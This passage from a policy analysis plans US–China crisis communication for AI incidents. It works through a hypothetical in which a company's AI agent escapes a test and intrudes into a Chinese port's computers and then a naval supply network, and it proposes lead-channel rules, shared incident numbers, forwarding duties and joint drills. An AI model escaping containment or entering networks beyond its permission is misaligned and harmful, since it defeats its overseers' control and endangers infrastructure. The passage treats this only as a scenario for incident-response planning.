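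The direct route has that advantage only if the sender picks the right agency. On the same figures, the single entry point would do better if the sender picked correctly less than 81 percent of the time, assuming a message to the wrong agency went no further. OpenAI could have written to the Signals Directorate, the cyber coordinator or the AI Safety Institute, but chose a public inbox. An official in Washington could also easily guess wrong about which Chinese ministry was responsible for a port's computers.

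A single entry point therefore works only as well as the handoffs that follow it. In the Australian case, the email crossed the border in seconds, and nearly all the delay after that was internal.

### An escaped agent in a port

A hypothetical case shows how the three options would cope. An American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a Chinese container port. Later it reaches a network that supplies the Chinese navy. The times below are assumptions, and most are generous:

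- **Hour 0:** The port's cranes stop.
- **Hour 4:** The developer recognizes its own agent and telephones CAISI.
- **Hour 5:** Washington has a warning about the port ready to send. It states that the US government did not order the activity.
- **Hour 8:** The agent follows a supplier's connection from the port to a network that the navy uses to order fuel and spare parts.
- **Hour 9:** The developer sees this in the agent's logs, and Washington has a warning about the naval network ready.

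Hour 4 is the most generous assumption. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, although it says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff at once. A developer that took the full 72 hours allowed by New York's RAISE Act would delay the first warning until the fourth day.

The table applies the documented time limits of each link to these assumptions.

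| | Separate AI channel | Existing links | New dialogue beside military links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the port warning | A civilian AI duty desk in Beijing | A Chinese cyber point of contact | The dialogue's contact, if it has one |
| When an answer is due | Around hour 6, if the desk has night staff (assumed) | Hour 29 or 53, using the 24- or 48-hour limit in tests of the UN directory | Around hour 6 with a staffed contact (assumed); otherwise no set time |
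| Who receives the naval warning | The same civilian desk | The defense ministry, over the DTL | The defense ministry, or the dialogue's military members |
| When an answer is due | Around hour 10 from the desk; unknown from the navy | Hour 33, if the ministry takes the full day it has to reply | Hour 33 over the DTL; unknown otherwise |
| Most likely failure | The desk does not reach the navy in time | The two American messages differ | Officials disagree about who should send the naval warning |

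The separate channel works best for the port. Technical staff at both ends could exchange the agent's network addresses within an hour or two, and the port could start blocking it. The trouble begins at hour 8, when specialists in the Chinese navy find an intruder in their supply network and trace it to American servers, on the same day that a major port has stopped working. If the warning has not reached them, this could easily look like preparation for a blockade or a war. The civilian desk has no authority over the armed forces, and may need approval from superiors even to pass them a message. Services Australia took five days to alert the Signals Directorate, even though both belonged to the same government and the Directorate was eager to help.

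Existing links would take the naval warning straight to the defense ministry, which is their main advantage here. But they may be too slow to help the port, and two American departments would be explaining one event to two Chinese ones. The Pentagon and the cyber contact would each have to mention both the port and the navy, or neither recipient would understand that a single agent had caused both problems.

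Godek and Elmgren's combination has the same gap. A naval supply network is military but consists of computers, so it is unclear whether the defense ministries or the new dialogue would handle an incident there. The first physical sign of trouble might be a ship that did not get its fuel, and officials could spend an hour deciding who should handle it. But the dialogue's subgroups would already have brought military and civilian officials together, so they might at least know whom to ask.

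Under all three options, Washington cannot warn Beijing about the naval network without revealing that it knows what the agent is doing there. It knows this from the developer's logs, which may contain copies of everything the agent has read, possibly including the fleet's fuel orders. China would want to know who had seen those logs, and some American intelligence officials might prefer to delay the warning and keep reading them. The governments could reduce China's suspicion by agreeing beforehand that a developer would lock such records and give access only to the engineers trying to stop the agent, but Beijing would have no easy way to check that this had been done.

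A warning would be most useful between hours 5 and 8, before the agent has touched anything military. If the defense ministry received a short notice at hour 5 that an American agent was loose in a port and might spread to connected networks, naval specialists who found an intruder three hours later could compare it with that description. None of the three options would produce this notice by itself, because the incident is still a civilian matter at hour 5.

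### Deciding which channel leads

When an incident falls under several channels, a lead-channel rule determines which one carries the full account. The other channels may carry messages only to repeat facts from the lead channel or to point to its contact.

Governments usually assign responsibility by type of emergency. In Australia, the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan* identifies the departments and agencies responsible for each part of the domestic response to a cyber incident. PM&C found that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of emergency, so the agencies that lead on each need to rethink their plans. In the port case, assigning the lead by type of emergency would put a cyber or AI office in charge at hour 5 and a defense ministry in charge at hour 8, when continuity mattered most.

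Under a simpler rule, the link that carried the first warning would remain the lead channel until both governments agreed to switch to another. Officials would always know where to find the authoritative account. The rule needs an exception for incidents that might lead to the use of force within hours, when a defense minister or president has to be able to call at once. Even then, the caller should start from the facts the lead channel has already sent.

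The two sides also need a fallback in case nobody answers on the lead channel. They could list their links in order and agree that if nobody acknowledged a warning within, say, 30 minutes, the sender would repeat the same text on the next link. A defense ministry that refused a call would then delay the message by half an hour instead of blocking it.

A rule for deciding which channel leads works under either option. It is easier to write with a separate AI channel, which is the obvious lead for civilian incidents, but more necessary with existing links, because there is some case for leading with any of the police, cyber and military lines.

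A shared incident number would support the rule with almost no extra work. The office that sends the first warning would assign the number, and every later message about the event would include it, whichever link carried the message. The Chinese navy could then see immediately that the Pentagon's warning at hour 9 concerned the same agent as the port warning at hour 5. Each update would also carry a version number and list what had changed, so that recipients could recognize corrections such as OpenAI's on credentials.

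Both governments may notice the same event and give it different numbers. China's cyber contact could send an inquiry about the port at hour 3, before Washington knew anything. The United States should then quote the Chinese number in its reply and use it from then on. Random numbers would avoid revealing how many warnings a government has sent. If the numbers ran in sequence, a government that received warning 14 would know that there had been 13 earlier ones, perhaps including some sent to other countries.

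A number is the easiest of these measures to adopt, though it doesn't ensure that anyone will read the message. The two governments could add it to an email, a formatted notice or the written request for a DTL call without changing the link itself.

### Copies, forwarding and drills

Under automatic copying, anyone who sent an AI warning over one link would also send a short copy over the others, which would produce the missing notice at hour 5. The Chinese defense ministry would hear from the Pentagon directly, without relying on civilian officials in Beijing to persuade the armed forces to listen.

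The sender should keep the copy short, because recipients may use the information differently. The Strategist's *Firebreaks for the digital age* explains that when an affected organization voluntarily gives information to Australia's cyber coordinator, the law bars other agencies from using it for regulation or law enforcement. The coordinator cannot compel anyone, so this protection is meant to encourage organizations to come forward quickly. If a US–Chinese channel automatically copied everything to the police in both countries, companies would probably disclose less, and later. A copy could contain the incident number, the time, the places affected, a statement that the government did not order the activity, and a contact. The company's name and the technical details could stay on the lead channel.

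Copying could also bring back the sixteen pairs if every recipient replies. The governments could avoid that by marking copies "for information" and accepting questions only on the lead channel.

The two sides would still need their existing links alongside a separate AI channel. If the military line is suspended or nobody answers it, a copy sent over it won't reach the defense ministry, and the civilian desk is again the only route. Copying the military also isn't suitable for every incident. The theft of model weights from a company may never involve the armed forces, and a military copy could cause the alarm that a civilian channel was supposed to avoid. The two sides could send military copies only for incidents that are still spreading or that might reach a military network.

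A duty to forward misdirected messages would address what went wrong at Services Australia, where specialists checked the email before forwarding it, and the checking took until the fifth day after it arrived. Any office that received a warning about an AI incident would have to pass it to the entry point before checking it, within a fixed time such as an hour, and tell the sender where it had gone.

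The duty would need a trigger that a tired junior employee could recognize. It might be any message in which a foreign government or an AI developer says that an AI system has acted without authorization. That would leave less room for debate than "a serious AI incident." OpenAI's email would have qualified. Some forwarded messages would turn out to be trivial, but these false alarms would do little harm because they would travel only within one government.

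Forwarding also works under either option, and it matters most when the sender could contact many different recipients. It would help with existing links because callers would have to choose among several, and with a new AI channel because many people would not know about it, at least in its early years, and would contact someone they already knew.

Australia's planned reforms deal mainly with the company's part of the delay. In November the government announced an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The regulator would be able to penalize companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from its review, which called for stronger information sharing between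 technical agencies and the cyber coordinator. Better sharing would address the delay in Canberra. Penalties alone would not, because a company could send a report within an hour, but to an inbox that staff check once a day.

Joint drills would show whether any of these rules worked. Existing tests of cyber contacts mostly check whether the right person replies. In a drill for overlapping incidents, the organizers should deliberately send a warning to the wrong office and measure how long it takes to reach the right one. Halfway through, they could move the imaginary agent from a port to a naval network and check whether the same channel stayed in the lead, whether both sides kept the same incident number, and whether the two defense ministries received the same account as the diplomats.

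The United States and China may hesitate to run such a drill together, since each would expose which of its offices are slow or do not communicate with each other. A drill also leaves out political decisions, such as the Chinese defense minister's choice not to use a working line in 2023, which no exercise would have predicted.

Each government can start without the other. With one entry point on each side, six of the seven connections lie within one government or the other, and only the seventh, between the two entry points, needs both. The United States could send a practice warning to a State Department desk now and time how long it takes to reach the Pentagon, CAISI and the Justice Department. China could do the same with its own ministries.
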